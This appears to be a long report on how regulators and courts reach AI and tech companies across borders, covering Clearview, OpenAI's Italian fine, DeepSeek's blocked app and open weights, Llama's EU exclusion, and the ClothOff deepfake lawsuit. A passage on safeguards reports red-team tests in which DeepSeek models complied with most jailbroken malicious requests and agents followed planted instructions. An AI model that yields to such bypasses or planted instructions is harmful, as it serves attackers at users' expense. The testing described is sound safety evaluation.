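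Action against customers has worked best. In 2021 Sweden's data-protection regulator fined the Swedish police SEK 2.5m (about €250,000) for using Clearview. The Dutch regulator has warned that using the service is illegal in the Netherlands too. A police force can't move abroad to escape its own country's regulator, so such threats are credible. They can take away Clearview's European revenue, but they don't stop it from collecting Europeans' photographs and selling searches elsewhere.

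### What Clearview changed

Clearview stopped offering its service in the EU and Britain, where police forces had tried it, and told the Dutch regulator that it served only agencies outside the EU. There is no sign that it deleted Europeans' facial data as regulators had ordered. The Dutch decision of May 2024 put Clearview's database at more than 30 billion photographs, according to Hunton, and by October 2025 the company claimed more than 60 billion.

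Much the same happened in other countries where Clearview had no assets. It left the Canadian market in 2020 during an investigation, then contested orders to delete Canadians' data. In 2021, Australia's privacy commissioner ordered it to stop collecting Australians' images and destroy those it held. The regulator announced in 2024 that it would take no further action, although it had not established that Clearview had complied.

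The clearest changes came from a separate lawsuit that the American Civil Liberties Union brought in Illinois. In a 2022 settlement, Clearview agreed to stop giving most private companies and individuals in the United States access to its database. It also agreed not to serve Illinois government agencies, including local police, for five years, and to let Illinois residents block their faces from search results. The settlement let Clearview keep the database, but the restriction on private customers also protected people outside Illinois, including foreigners whose faces American businesses or individuals might otherwise have searched.

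### Companies that need European customers

Clearview could give up the European market with little loss because its main customers are American police forces and government agencies. It can collect pictures of Europeans who have never bought its product or heard of it. The leading American developers, by contrast, earn money from European consumers and businesses and have offices and staff in Europe. A regulator can seize a local subsidiary's assets if the subsidiary is liable, and may be able to intercept payments that European customers owe the parent.

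Alexandersson (2026) makes the same point in *GRANITE ACT*, arguing that American shield laws might protect small platforms but would not stop Europe from enforcing decisions against the European subsidiaries and assets of large ones. For a company with no seizable assets in Europe, whether to pay a fine depends partly on what access to the European market is worth. If such a developer expects €500m of future profit from Europe, it is better off paying a €100m fine than leaving, but leaving would be cheaper than paying a €600m fine.

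Ofcom's record roughly illustrates how companies respond. In October 2026 its chief executive, Melanie Dawes, told a parliamentary committee that companies had paid two of the eleven fines Ofcom had imposed under the Online Safety Act since March 2025. Of the sites that had not paid, four had blocked British users and three were operating unchanged. But Byrne says Ofcom had sent demands to about 200 American platforms and that only four, all his clients, refused. The others may not have complied fully, and many may have had more to lose in Britain than 4chan did.

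The AI developer most like Clearview would be a small company that releases open-weight models, has no staff or assets in Europe and sells nothing there. Europeans could still download its models, but a European regulator would have no European revenue to threaten.

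## OpenAI in Italy and Ireland: how a subsidiary changes the regulator

Like Clearview, OpenAI had no office or subsidiary in the EU when it launched ChatGPT in November 2022. The GDPR applied to OpenAI only because it offered a service to people there. But OpenAI wanted to keep its European users, and within a few months it set up a company in Dublin. The subsidiary changed which regulator could fine OpenAI, and in March 2026 a court in Rome annulled a €15m Italian fine for that reason alone.

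### Thirty regulators or one

National authorities share enforcement of the GDPR. How they divide the work depends on whether a company has an establishment in the European Economic Area (EEA), which consists of the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway.

A company without an establishment answers to the authority of every country where it offers its service. Each of the thirty authorities can investigate and fine it separately, as several did with Clearview. Once the company has an establishment, it answers mainly to the authority of the country where that establishment, or its main one, is located. Under this system, called the one-stop shop, the lead authority handles cases that affect people in more than one country. It must share its draft decisions with the other authorities concerned. If they object and it doesn't accept their objections, the European Data Protection Board, which brings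 together the national authorities, settles the dispute.

The other authorities keep a few powers. They can deal with cases that affect only people in their own country, or that the lead authority declines. They can also order temporary measures for up to three months if people need urgent protection.

### Italy suspends ChatGPT

On 20 March 2023 a bug let some ChatGPT users see the titles of other people's conversations. It may also have exposed the names, email addresses and partial card details of paying subscribers, including 440 people in Italy. Ten days later Italy's data-protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing the data of people in Italy, and OpenAI blocked users there.

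The bug prompted the case, but the Garante per la protezione dei dati personali's final decision, *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024), lists wider objections: OpenAI had not shown a legal basis for training its models on personal data, had not told people that it was using data about them from the web, and did not check users' ages.

On 11 April the Garante set nine conditions for lifting the order, seven of them with a deadline of 30 April. On 28 April OpenAI reported that it had met those seven, and ChatGPT returned to Italy. The main changes were:

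- OpenAI published a notice explaining how it used personal data in training.
- Europeans got online forms to object to the use of their data or ask for its deletion.
- OpenAI named "legitimate interest" as its legal basis for training. This ground requires a company to weigh its own purpose against the effect on the people concerned.
- New users had to give their date of birth. Children under 13 could not open an account, and those aged 13 to 17 had to confirm that a parent had agreed.

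These changes affected the service around the model and did not require OpenAI to retrain the model itself. OpenAI told the Garante that it was still researching how to correct false statements about people. Some of the changes also applied outside Italy, but a stricter age check, which OpenAI later bought from the outside firm Yoti, was only for Italian users.

OpenAI handled one of the two remaining conditions badly. It was supposed to agree the contents of a public information campaign with the Garante and run the campaign on Italian radio and television, in newspapers and online by 15 May. Instead, without first consulting the regulator, it placed notices in two newspapers and its chief technology officer gave an interview to one of them. ChatGPT was already back online by then, so OpenAI had less reason to hurry.

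### The Irish company takes over

OpenAI incorporated OpenAI Ireland Ltd on 24 March 2023 and opened a Dublin office that September. On 15 February 2024 the Irish company took over providing ChatGPT to users in the EEA and Switzerland. The Irish Data Protection Commission recognised it as OpenAI's European establishment and so became the lead authority.

OpenAI's *Privacy Policy* (2024) names the Irish company as these users' "controller", the GDPR's term for whoever decides why and how to use personal data and is responsible for that use. British users still deal with OpenAI OpCo, LLC, the American operating company. Under OpenAI's *Data Processing Addendum* (2025), business customers in the EEA and Switzerland likewise contract with the Irish company, and the rest contract with the American one.

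OpenAI told the Garante that it had trained GPT-3 in the United States before ChatGPT existed, and that the GDPR did not apply at the time. The Garante addressed its findings about training to the American company. The privacy policy makes OpenAI's Irish subsidiary responsible for users' data, but a separate help article explains how OpenAI trains its models. A user in Milan therefore has a contract with the Irish subsidiary, but people in San Francisco probably still decide what goes into the model.

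Critics doubted from the start that the Dublin office would decide much. Techzine's *OpenAI's new Dublin office does not resolve any privacy concerns* found only five job openings there and described the office as little more than the seat of a legal entity. The European Data Protection Board has said that an establishment must be a real and lasting operation, but the Rome court accepted Ireland's recognition of the subsidiary without examining what its staff did.

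### The fine and the appeal

The Garante opened formal proceedings on 26 January 2024, just under three weeks before the Irish company took over. On 20 December the Garante announced a fine of €15m and ordered a new six-month information campaign. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With First AI GDPR Fine by Italian Privacy Body* (2024) called the fine the first GDPR penalty over generative AI.

Of the total, €9m was for the failings over legal basis, transparency and age checks, €5.68m for the botched campaign, and €320,000 for not reporting the bug to the Garante. The fine came to about 1.6% of OpenAI's 2023 revenue of just over $1bn. The Garante punished only breaches that it considered finished before 15 February 2024. It sent Ireland the breaches it considered ongoing, including ChatGPT's false statements about people.

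OpenAI could have closed the case by paying half the fine. It appealed instead, and on 18 March 2026 the Tribunale di Roma (2026) annulled the whole decision. Judge Damiana Colla reasoned as follows:

1. The GDPR does not explicitly cover a company that gains an establishment in the middle of a case. The European Data Protection Board filled the gap in a 2019 opinion, under which a pending case moves to the new lead authority unless the first authority has already made a final decision.
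2. Italy had opened its case lawfully, but did not decide it until November 2024, nearly nine months after Ireland became the lead authority. It should have handed the case over.
3. The Garante argued that the opinion applied only to continuing breaches, because it describes the problem as arising "mainly" with those. The judge replied that "mainly" does not mean "only".
4. A regulator's power to act cannot depend on whether a breach is finished. If it did, a court would have to examine the breach before it knew whether the regulator could bring the case at all.

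She added that other national authorities had sent their files on OpenAI to Ireland. She did not decide whether OpenAI had broken the law.

*Establish, Then Escape?*, an article on the European Law Blog, criticizes the ruling for overlooking that a lead authority gets its power from a company's establishment, and OpenAI had none in Europe when it launched ChatGPT. Ireland may therefore be unable to punish breaches from that time either. On this reading, a company under investigation by a dozen authorities could end every pending case by opening a subsidiary a month before the first fine.

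The law firm ADVANT Nctm is less worried, writing in *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026) that the file "merely changes hands" and that Ireland will presumably take it up. The board's opinion supports this view, since there would be little point in sending a case to an authority that could not decide it. But the Court of Rome didn't explain where Ireland's power over the earlier conduct comes from, and only the EU's Court of Justice could settle the question for all member states. No Irish inquiry into ChatGPT's launch or appeal by the Garante has been reported, so nobody is currently known to be pursuing the breaches that Italy found.

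### Was it arbitrage?

The GDPR applies equally in Italy and Ireland, whereas a move between countries usually changes the law a company faces. Any arbitrage here would therefore have to lie in how the two regulators enforce the GDPR.

Dealing with one regulator instead of thirty is attractive to a company even if that regulator is strict, because the company avoids answering the same questions thirty times. It does not necessarily reduce the fines the company can expect. If ten authorities each have a 30% chance of fining it €15m, its expected fines total €45m. The total is the same if one lead authority has a 30% chance of imposing a €150m fine for the whole of Europe. Expected fines fall only if the lead authority is less likely to act or sets lower fines. If the chance of the €150m fine were 10%, for example, they would fall to €15m.

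The timing mostly favours OpenAI, which had evidently chosen Ireland before Italy intervened. It reported the bug to the Irish regulator on 23 March 2023, the day before it incorporated the Irish company and a week before Italy's order. The privacy policy that took effect with the switch was dated 15 December 2023, six weeks before the Garante's formal charges. But the Garante had been investigating since March, and authorities in several other countries had also opened cases. ITPro's *OpenAI’s Irish data processing move could ward off regulatory scrutiny* interpreted the switch as an attempt to reduce regulatory risk.

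So OpenAI had good reasons, unrelated to escaping Italy, to open a European subsidiary. It is unknown whether it preferred Ireland partly for its regulator. Apple, Google and Meta had already put their European headquarters there, partly because of low corporate tax. But after the Rome ruling, other companies have a clearer reason to choose their lead regulator carefully and to get the subsidiary recognised before anyone reaches a decision. ADVANT Nctm describes the choice of country as "a strategic lever for risk management".

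### Ireland's enforcement record

Measured by fines, Ireland's privacy regulator is the toughest in the EU. It had imposed about €2.8bn in GDPR fines by mid-2024, more than any other country's regulator, according to European Commission figures in PPC Land's *Italian court kills OpenAI's €15M fine and it wasn't even close* (2026). It imposed about €531m more in 2025, nearly all of it in one fine on TikTok, according to Arthur Cox's *The Data Protection Commission's 2025 Annual Report*.

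Ireland's Data Protection Commission has also intervened in AI training, so far without fines. In June 2024 it persuaded Meta to pause plans to train models on Europeans' public Facebook and Instagram posts. Meta resumed in May 2025 with clearer notices, easier ways to object and some technical safeguards. In August 2024 the commission went to the Irish High Court to stop X from using Europeans' public posts to train Grok, the chatbot made by xAI. X agreed to stop permanently, and the case ended in September. Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) calls this the first time any lead authority had used such powers over AI. The commission opened a full inquiry into the use of X posts to train Grok in April 2025, and another into sexual images that people made with Grok in February 2026. It could act against X because X, like OpenAI, has a subsidiary in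 Dublin.

Critics say the large fines are mostly nominal. The privacy group noyb claims that the Irish regulator has collected only 0.6% of the fines it has imposed on big American technology companies. But noyb campaigns against the regulator, and much of the money is under appeal. Unlike Clearview, these companies have ample assets in Ireland and may still have to pay. Delay does weaken a fine, however. If a company can earn 8% a year on its money, paying a €100m fine five years late is equivalent to paying €68m on time.

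Investigations can take even longer. One case began with a complaint on the GDPR's first day in May 2018, and in January 2025 the EU's General Court was still rejecting the Irish regulator's objections to investigating Meta further. Other national authorities thought Ireland's draft decision on WhatsApp was too lenient, and the European Data Protection Board made the Irish regulator raise the fine, which came to €225m in 2021. Noyb also criticised the 2025 appointment of Niamh Sweeney, a former head of public policy at Facebook Ireland, as one of the regulator's three commissioners.

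Few of these problems are unique to Ireland. Across the EEA, only 1.3% of GDPR cases between 2018 and 2023 ended in a fine. Portugal's authority opened 3,201 cases in 2025 and imposed two fines, totalling €47,000. Companies also win appeals elsewhere. In the same month as the Rome ruling, a Luxembourg court annulled a €746m fine on Amazon because the regulator had not properly assessed fault and proportionality. A company looking for the least active regulator in Europe could probably find one less active than Ireland's. And as the WhatsApp case showed, stricter authorities can still influence decisions after a company has chosen its regulator.

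The law on training AI may matter more than the choice of regulator. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changing the GDPR to make clear that companies can rely on legitimate interest to train AI. If the change passes, one of Italy's main objections to ChatGPT would be much harder for any EU regulator to raise.

### What the suspension achieved and the fine did not

A company that opens a subsidiary gains some influence over who regulates it, but puts staff, revenue and bank accounts within that regulator's reach. The subsidiary may also make it easier for injured users to get a remedy. They can sue under the GDPR in their own country, and Irish courts will generally enforce a judgment from another EU state against an Irish company.

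Italy could have collected its €15m fine almost at once if it had won the appeal. The court suspended the fine while the appeal was pending, on condition that OpenAI provide a guarantee from a bank or insurer for the full amount, payable on demand.

Any national authority in the EU can still act against a company that stays outside the bloc. In July 2026 the Garante imposed a €158,000 fine on the American company behind Character.AI, a service for chatting with invented characters, partly because it was late to appoint an EU representative, Radiocor reported. A fine of that size is unlikely to persuade a company to open an office in Dublin.

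The Garante's suspension order worked much faster on OpenAI than its fine did. OpenAI made the first seven changes within 29 days of the order. The fine came almost 21 months after the order, and the court annulled it 15 months later. Cross-Border Data Forum credits the order with concrete improvements to a product used by hundreds of millions of people, and points out that no fine was needed to get them.

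A company can postpone paying a fine by appealing, but it loses users every day that a suspension lasts. ChatGPT had about 1.8 million monthly users in Italy at the time. The paid version was only two months old, so OpenAI was probably losing little Italian revenue. The greater risk was that other countries would follow Italy's example, and regulators in France, Spain and Germany opened investigations that spring.

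The suspension also had limits. The changes it produced required little of OpenAI, which might have resisted much more if a regulator had wanted it to retrain a model. Once the Garante lifted the order, it had only the threat of a fine to make OpenAI run the campaign properly. OpenAI did not do so, and the fine later failed in court. Now that OpenAI has an Irish establishment, Italy could still order an urgent suspension, but for no more than three months. It would need Ireland or the European Data Protection Board to keep the measure in place after that.

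## DeepSeek: a blocked app and a downloadable model

Two years after suspending ChatGPT, Italy's Garante tried the same measure on the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek, with much less effect. The company behind it, also called DeepSeek, was founded in Hangzhou in 2023 and released its R1 model in January 2025. The company said R1 matched OpenAI's o1 at a fraction of the cost, and within days its app topped Apple's American app store.

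DeepSeek runs the model behind its app and website, and stores what users type on servers in China. It also publishes its models' weights, which a company can run on its own computers in Frankfurt without sending anything to China. European regulators could act against the app much as they had against ChatGPT, but they had no comparable way to act against the weights.

### Italy blocks the app

On 28 January 2025 the Garante asked the two Chinese companies behind the app what personal data they collected, on what legal basis, and whether they stored it in China. They replied that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them, according to Garante privacy's *Intelligenza artificiale* (2025). They also said they had removed the app from the Italian app stores. The Garante confirmed this but found that the website still worked in Italy and existing users could still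 use the service. On 30 January it ordered the companies to stop processing Italian users' data and opened an investigation.

The companies' legal claim was weak because they were offering a service to people in the EU. *DeepSeek One Year Later* (Christakis and Raj, 2026) reports that every data-protection authority that considered the claim rejected it. But the Garante still had no assets to seize. OpenAI had wanted to keep its European users and made its first changes within a month, whereas the order against DeepSeek was still in force on 29 January 2026.

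DeepSeek did make some concessions in Europe. In February 2025 it published a privacy policy with a section for European users. On 28 May it appointed an EU representative, a week after the Greek authority ordered it to. Christakis and Raj conclude that regulators may get faster results from specific, easily checked demands than from broad investigations. This demand was also cheap to meet, since DeepSeek hired a Viennese firm that provides representation and did not have to place any of its own assets in Europe.

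### South Korea gets changes

DeepSeek was much more cooperative in South Korea. The country's privacy regulator, the Personal Information Protection Commission, said the company had "acknowledged that considerations for domestic privacy laws were somewhat lacking" (Fortune, 2025). On 15 February DeepSeek removed the app from Korean app stores at the regulator's request, but existing users could keep using it.

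The commission published its findings on 24 April. DeepSeek had sent Korean users' data to four companies in China and the United States without telling the users or getting their consent. One of them, a cloud company affiliated with ByteDance, had received the full text of users' prompts. DeepSeek said it needed to share data for security and to improve the service, but the commission replied that neither purpose required whole prompts. Korea JoongAng Daily's *DeepSeek ordered to revise personal data policies, delete mishandled user information* (2025) describes what the company had changed by then:

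- Users could refuse to let DeepSeek train its models on what they typed.
- DeepSeek had stopped sending prompts to the cloud company.
- It had added age checks, having launched without safeguards for children under 14.
- It had submitted a new privacy policy to the regulator and promised to publish it in Korean.

Downloads resumed on 28 April, about ten weeks after they stopped. The regulator had also told DeepSeek to delete the prompts it had already transferred, but Asia Business Daily's *DeepSeek Resumes App Downloads in Korea After Two Months* reported that officials had not yet verified the deletion. The new privacy policy was public, but the regulator needed evidence from DeepSeek, a company in Beijing, to confirm that the prompts were gone.

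Christakis and Raj suggest several reasons for the different treatment. The Korean regulator had issued tough orders before, including one to destroy AI models trained on unlawfully obtained data. Korea also had stricter rules on local representatives, and DeepSeek may have valued the Korean market more than any single European one. The last reason seems the most convincing, since DeepSeek had no registered representative in Korea when it launched and a Korean fine might have been as hard to collect as an Italian one. DeepSeek also reportedly had fewer than 200 employees and may have found it easier to satisfy one regulator than a dozen.

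DeepSeek did not extend all of its Korean changes to other countries. In January 2026, Europeans still could not opt out of having their prompts used for training. As with other precautions that a developer can apply country by country, users got this option only where a regulator had the leverage to obtain it.

### Berlin turns to the app stores

On 6 May 2025 the Berlin Commissioner for Data Protection (2025) told DeepSeek to remove its apps from the German app stores, stop sending users' data to China, or meet the GDPR's conditions for such transfers. DeepSeek did none of these. *Apple, Google warned by Germany that DeepSeek is illegal* (Matussek, 2025) reports that the commissioner, Meike Kamp, could have fined the company but decided against it because she could not enforce a fine in China. Regulators rarely admit so openly that doubts about collecting a fine affected their decision.

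Kamp turned instead to companies that European authorities could reach. On 27 June she notified Apple and Google, which distribute apps in Europe through Irish subsidiaries, that DeepSeek's app was illegal content. The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, required them to consider the notice but not to agree with it. Both refused to block the app. The Berlin data protection authority's annual report (Berliner Beauftragte für Datenschutz und Informationsfreiheit, *Jahresbericht 2025*) says the authority would complain to both companies about their decisions and could then go to an out-of-court dispute body. The app was still in the German app stores in January 2026.

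Apple and Google had some reason to hesitate. The Cross-Border Data Forum's *From Transfers to Takedowns* warns that such notices make app stores decide complex privacy disputes, and that an app could become "illegal" in one EU country but not in another. Kamp's legal theory was also open to challenge. She relied on the GDPR's rules for transferring data abroad, but under the European Data Protection Board's guidelines, those rules do not apply when a foreign company collects data directly from its users. DeepSeek might still have broken other rules, such as the duty to keep data secure, which the Garante had cited.

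Even if the stores had agreed, the block would not have covered the website or phones that come with DeepSeek installed, as some Huawei phones do. It also would not have affected the model's downloadable weights.

### Following a copy of the weights

Microsoft began offering R1 through its Azure cloud service on 29 January 2025, the day before Italy's order, and Amazon followed a day later. Microsoft bans its employees from using DeepSeek's app, but a company that runs the weights itself controls where the data goes.

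Suppose a Spanish firm builds a medication adviser on DeepSeek's weights and runs the model on an American company's cloud. The adviser recommends a dangerous dose, and a user in Madrid ends up in hospital. Four companies handled the model before it reached the user.

| Company | Can a Spanish court reach it? | What do its terms disclaim? | What could it have done? |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, the developer | A court might hear the claim, but DeepSeek has no EU establishment | All warranties and liability | Trained the model to handle questions about doses safely, and tested it |
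| Hugging Face, the download site | Partly: it is American, with an office in Paris | Responsibility for what others upload | Added a warning or removed the files |
| The cloud company | Yes, if it has European subsidiaries and assets | Usually, most of its business customers' losses | Tested the model, filtered its answers or declined to offer it |
| The Spanish firm | Yes | Whatever consumer law allows | Tested it on doses, had a pharmacist check the answers or not launched it |

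DeepSeek released R1 under the MIT licence, a standard licence that lets anyone use, change and sell the model. The licence provides the model "as is" and says the authors are not liable for any claim. The patient never agreed to these terms, so the disclaimer does not by itself defeat a claim against DeepSeek. It mainly affects the Spanish firm, which will find it hard to recover from DeepSeek any money it has to pay the patient.

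It may also be hard to tell who caused the error. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2026) points out that a company can fine-tune a model, meaning train it further for a particular use, without knowing how the developer built it. The developer may not know what the model will be used for. DeepSeek could blame the Spanish firm's changes, and the firm could blame the original model. The patient can avoid much of this dispute by suing the firm for the adviser as a whole.

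The Spanish firm is the easiest company to sue and knows most about how people will use the adviser, but DeepSeek may be able to prevent the error at lower cost. Suppose 500 businesses build on the same weights, and a safeguard would prevent €30,000 of expected harm at each, or €15m in all. DeepSeek could build the safeguard into the model once for €2m, while adding it separately would cost each business €20,000, or €10m in all. DeepSeek leaves it out because it has almost no chance of having to pay for the harm. A business also leaves it out if it expects to pay for less than two thirds of the harm it causes, since the safeguard would then cost more than it saves the business.

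A cloud company that serves all 500 businesses could also build the safeguard once. If it cost the same €2m, each business's share would be €4,000. Businesses that expect to be liable would have good reason to buy it, even if the cloud company owes the patient nothing.

### Why nobody can recall published weights

DeepSeek cannot recall its weights the way a carmaker recalls a faulty car, because it has no list of the people who hold them and their copies keep working without contacting the company. It can publish a safer version but cannot make anyone install it. A court can order Hugging Face or a cloud company to remove the files, but anyone with a copy can upload them again elsewhere, and the court cannot effectively order people it cannot identify to stop.

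The Berlin authority's annual report describes a similar problem with personal data. Once a language model has absorbed a fact about someone, the developer may be able to remove it only by deleting or retraining the whole model. If the developer has published the model, every copy must also be deleted or retrained.

An order against the main hosts could still reduce use. The full version of R1 has 671 billion parameters and needs a server that few individuals can afford, so most people who want it have to rent access. But DeepSeek also released smaller models that run on an ordinary laptop, and such an order would do little to reduce their use.

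A US order published on 20 October 2026 required civilian federal agencies to stop buying DeepSeek's products and remove those they had. *USA verbannen DeepSeek aus allen Bundesbehörden* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the order also covers other companies' products "developed using DeepSeek implementations", though agencies have 60 days to request an exemption or an extension. *US bans use of China's DeepSeek by govt agencies* (Hürriyet Daily News) reports that the Department of Homeland Security warned of sensitive data going to China. That concern applies more to the app than to model weights running on an American server.

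The government owns these computers and can set conditions for its suppliers, so it has far more control over them than a regulator has over the public. Udinmwen (2026), in *DHS orders federal agencies to eliminate DeepSeek from their systems*, still expects the government to have trouble finding the third-party products. The order does not cover private use.

### How well the safeguards hold

Independent tests have found that Chinese open-weight models have weak built-in safeguards. In autumn 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) reported that a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common method of bypassing its refusals, compared with 8% for the American models it tested. AI agents built on the DeepSeek model were also about twelve times as likely as those built on the American models to follow malicious instructions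 planted by testers.

CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which promotes American AI exports, so it has a stake in the comparison. But researchers at Cisco had found similar results in January 2025, when R1 failed to block any of 50 harmful prompts. Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 failed on 96% in their tests, so the weakness was not limited to Chinese models.

Even good safeguards are less dependable in an open-weight model, because others can remove them. A host should assume that the model's refusals will fail, and add filters, monitoring and tests for the intended use. Agents that can send emails or spend money need particular care, because a planted instruction can do more damage through them. Microsoft said it had tested R1 for safety before offering it. But these measures protect only the host's customers, and anyone who wants to avoid them can download the weights.

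### How capable the models are, and who uses them

In October 2026 the research group Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models were only six to seven months behind the best closed models in cybersecurity, so weak safeguards matter more than they would if the gap were large.

Liability can make a developer that courts can reach keep a dangerous ability out of its closed model or guard it closely. If an open-weight model acquires the same ability six months later, the precaution has delayed the ability's spread by about six months. That delay can be valuable, for example by giving people time to repair software before attackers have the same tools, but the protection lasts only if the later developer also takes care.

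Chinese models are also popular abroad. Christakis and Raj cite Stanford University research showing that Chinese developers accounted for 17.1% of model downloads on Hugging Face in the year to August 2025, compared with 15.8% for American developers. By September 2025, 63% of new fine-tuned models on the site were built on Chinese models. Downloads are a crude measure of use, since one company may download the same file hundreds of times while another downloads it once and serves a million people.

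Microsoft, which competes with DeepSeek, estimated DeepSeek's market share at 56% in Belarus, 49% in Cuba, 43% in Russia and 18% in Ethiopia, but found little use in North America and Europe. American services are restricted or unavailable in several of the countries where DeepSeek has its highest shares, and a free chatbot appeals to people who can't afford a subscription.

Christakis and Raj conclude that regulators slowed DeepSeek in the West but not elsewhere, noting that downloads of its models rose 960% in the nine months after R1's release. The figure is weak evidence about the privacy orders because it counts downloads of model weights, and the orders concerned the app. DeepSeek might also have stayed small in the West without any regulation, since users there had plenty of other chatbots. The figure does support their broader argument that a threat to withdraw market access has limited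 force against a company that can grow elsewhere.

### Llama's European exclusion

Meta used its licences to restrict the use of some of its open-weight models in the EU. Llama 3.2, released in September 2024, included models that could process images as well as text. Its licence gave no rights in those models to individuals living in the EU or companies with their main place of business there. Llama 4, released in April 2025, had a similar exclusion, which covered every model because all of them could process images.

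Meta had blamed "the unpredictable nature of the European regulatory environment". Its main complaint was about the GDPR and training on Europeans' posts. The Irish regulator had recently persuaded Meta to pause that training.

The exclusion does little to protect Europeans, because it does not apply to people who use a finished product containing the models. A company in Texas can build an app on Llama 4 and offer it to people in Lisbon, but a company in Lisbon may not. Users in Lisbon are exposed to the same model and lose the chance of having a local company to sue. European researchers also lose permission to run the models to look for faults. The exclusion is only a licence term, so the models still work for Europeans who ignore it.

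Meta benefits more from the exclusion, but it is not fully protected. The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models begin when a provider places a model on the EU market. Under European Commission guidelines from July 2025, a developer can avoid these duties by clearly ruling out use of the model in the EU, including in other companies' products. A company that then brings such a product to Europe takes on the provider's duties. It is doubtful that Meta's exclusion is clear enough, because it makes an exception for users of finished products. The licence also does not bind an injured person who never agreed to it, and Meta, unlike DeepSeek, has a large European business with assets that could be seized.

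### Does open release evade liability?

Critics of open release argue that the developer gains users and influence while others bear the harm. The developer disclaims liability in the licence, cannot monitor the copies and can blame whoever modified them. Defenders reply that responsibility moves to the businesses that deploy the model, which are often easier to sue than the developer.

For DeepSeek, the defenders are right about compensation. Suppose a Spanish patient injured by DeepSeek's own app has a 5% chance of collecting damages from DeepSeek. If the injury comes instead from a Spanish firm's adviser that uses DeepSeek's weights, the patient also has a 70% chance of collecting from the firm. Open release therefore helps the patient, but DeepSeek has almost no reason to be careful in either case.

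The critics have a better case against a developer with assets in Europe. If the same patient would have a 60% chance of collecting from Meta if Meta ran the service itself, but only 10% if a small firm ran the model, publishing the weights would greatly weaken Meta's incentive to make the model safe. Developers usually give other reasons for open release, such as attracting users and outside improvements, but it would weaken their incentive whatever the motive.

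The defenders' reply also fails when no business stands between the developer and the user. If a criminal runs the weights at home to write malicious software, the victim has no deployer to sue, and the criminal is unlikely to be able to pay for the damage. Precautions by the developer would be most valuable in such cases, but liability gives an unreachable developer no reason to take them.

Defenders also say that open release lets outsiders examine the model, and the tests of DeepSeek's safeguards support this, although finding a fault does not fix the copies already in use. Publishing the model could also help in court, because an expert can run the exact version that injured someone, whereas the developer of a hosted model may have changed or withdrawn that version.

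Wang and colleagues recommend regulating uses of AI, and everyone who contributes to the risk of a given use, rather than the model alone. For the medication adviser, this would mean clear duties for the Spanish firm and perhaps the cloud company. This approach works less well for abilities that are dangerous no matter who uses them, such as helping with cyberattacks, because the people most likely to misuse them will not follow rules for deployers. Large cloud companies can also put pressure on a developer by refusing to offer its model until it improves the safeguards. DeepSeek gains users and reputation when American clouds carry its models, but since it charges nothing for the weights, it would lose little money if they stopped.

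## Sexual deepfakes: ClothOff and Grok

People have used ClothOff and Grok to make fake sexual images of women and girls without their consent. ClothOff is a website that turns a photograph of a clothed person into a realistic nude. Its owner is a company registered in the British Virgin Islands, and its alleged operators live in Belarus. Grok is a chatbot made by xAI, now called SpaceXAI, which has valuable assets in the United States. Through the social network X, where Grok posts many of its replies, the company also has European offices, advertisers and apps in the main app stores.

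Comparing ClothOff with Grok gives some idea of how much it matters whether victims and regulators can reach a company. The comparison is imperfect because ClothOff exists to make these images, while Grok has many other uses.

### The New Jersey lawsuit

In 2023 a classmate allegedly used ClothOff on an Instagram photograph of a 14-year-old girl in New Jersey. The girl first sued people who had used the site, mainly to find out what had happened. Her lawyer, Shane Vogt, told Indicator, a publication about online deception, that suing them produced little information. The claims relied partly on child pornography laws, so people invoked their constitutional right not to incriminate themselves.

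In October 2025, aged 17, she sued the company behind the site in federal court, with help from Vogt and a Yale Law School clinic. The suit names AI/Robotics Venture Strategy 3 Ltd. and two siblings from Minsk, Alaiksandr Babichau and Dasha Babicheva, whom it accuses of developing and running the service. India Weekly reports that the suit also names the messaging service Telegram as a nominal defendant because it hosted bots that gave access to ClothOff. A nominal defendant is included mainly so that the court can give it orders.

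The plaintiff wants the court to remove the site from the internet and erase its content, according to the radio station New Jersey 101.5. Her central complaint, as Mealey's reported in *Minor Sues Over ClothOff AI That Turns Images Into 'Hyperrealistic' Porn* (2025), is that ClothOff lacks safeguards to prevent sexual images of children. ClothOff told Fox News that making such images with its service is "technically impossible". That is hard to believe, since Spanish police had investigated its use on at least 20 girls aged 11 to 17 in one town.

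The case cannot go far until the plaintiff has served the defendants (formally delivered the court papers). Indicator wrote that their location was probably the biggest obstacle. A British Virgin Islands company must have a registered agent there who can receive papers, but the agent's address does not show where to find the people running the website. Plaintiffs normally serve defendants in Belarus through the Hague Service Convention, under which a government office delivers the papers.

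If that fails, a judge can allow another method, such as email. Kalish and Madara's *Federal Court Approves Email and Website Service on Foreign Defendant* describes the test that the federal court in New Jersey applies. No treaty may forbid the method, the method must be likely to reach the defendant, and the plaintiff must have made an honest attempt at ordinary service. In that case, the court refused the plaintiff's first request because it lacked supporting facts. The court agreed only after the plaintiff showed that it could not confirm the defendant's address in China.

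Serving legal papers on defendants in Belarus may be easier than expected. In a case that Amazon brought, the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington's *Order Granting Motion for Alternative Service* (2024) noted that Belarus had joined the convention without expressly objecting to service by email. But judges differ, and Katten's *Kattison Avenue Newsletter* (2026) describes an order in which an American court refused to relax the usual service requirements, although more lenient courts had done so. Telegram can also be hard to serve. Australia's online-safety regulator was still struggling to serve papers on it in August 2026, according to *Telegram lawsuit held up by Australian regulator's difficulties serving platform* (Sinha, 2026).

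If ClothOff's owner receives the papers and ignores them, the judge can decide the case without it. Collecting damages would still be difficult, because British Virgin Islands courts follow the English approach, under which a foreign judgment generally binds a company only if it was present in the foreign country or accepted its courts' authority. An order to Telegram, or to the firms that provide the site's web address and servers, would probably help the plaintiff more than damages would. By early December 2026, no ruling had been reported, nor any sign that the suit had closed the site.

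### Can an American court judge a foreign website?

The New Jersey court also needs personal jurisdiction, the power to bind a particular defendant. Away from a company's home courts, American judges apply a test that began with the Supreme Court's decision in *International Shoe v. Washington* (1945):

1. The company must have deliberately directed some activity at the state, such as selling to people there.
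2. The claim must arise from that activity or relate to it.
3. It must be fair to make the company defend itself there.

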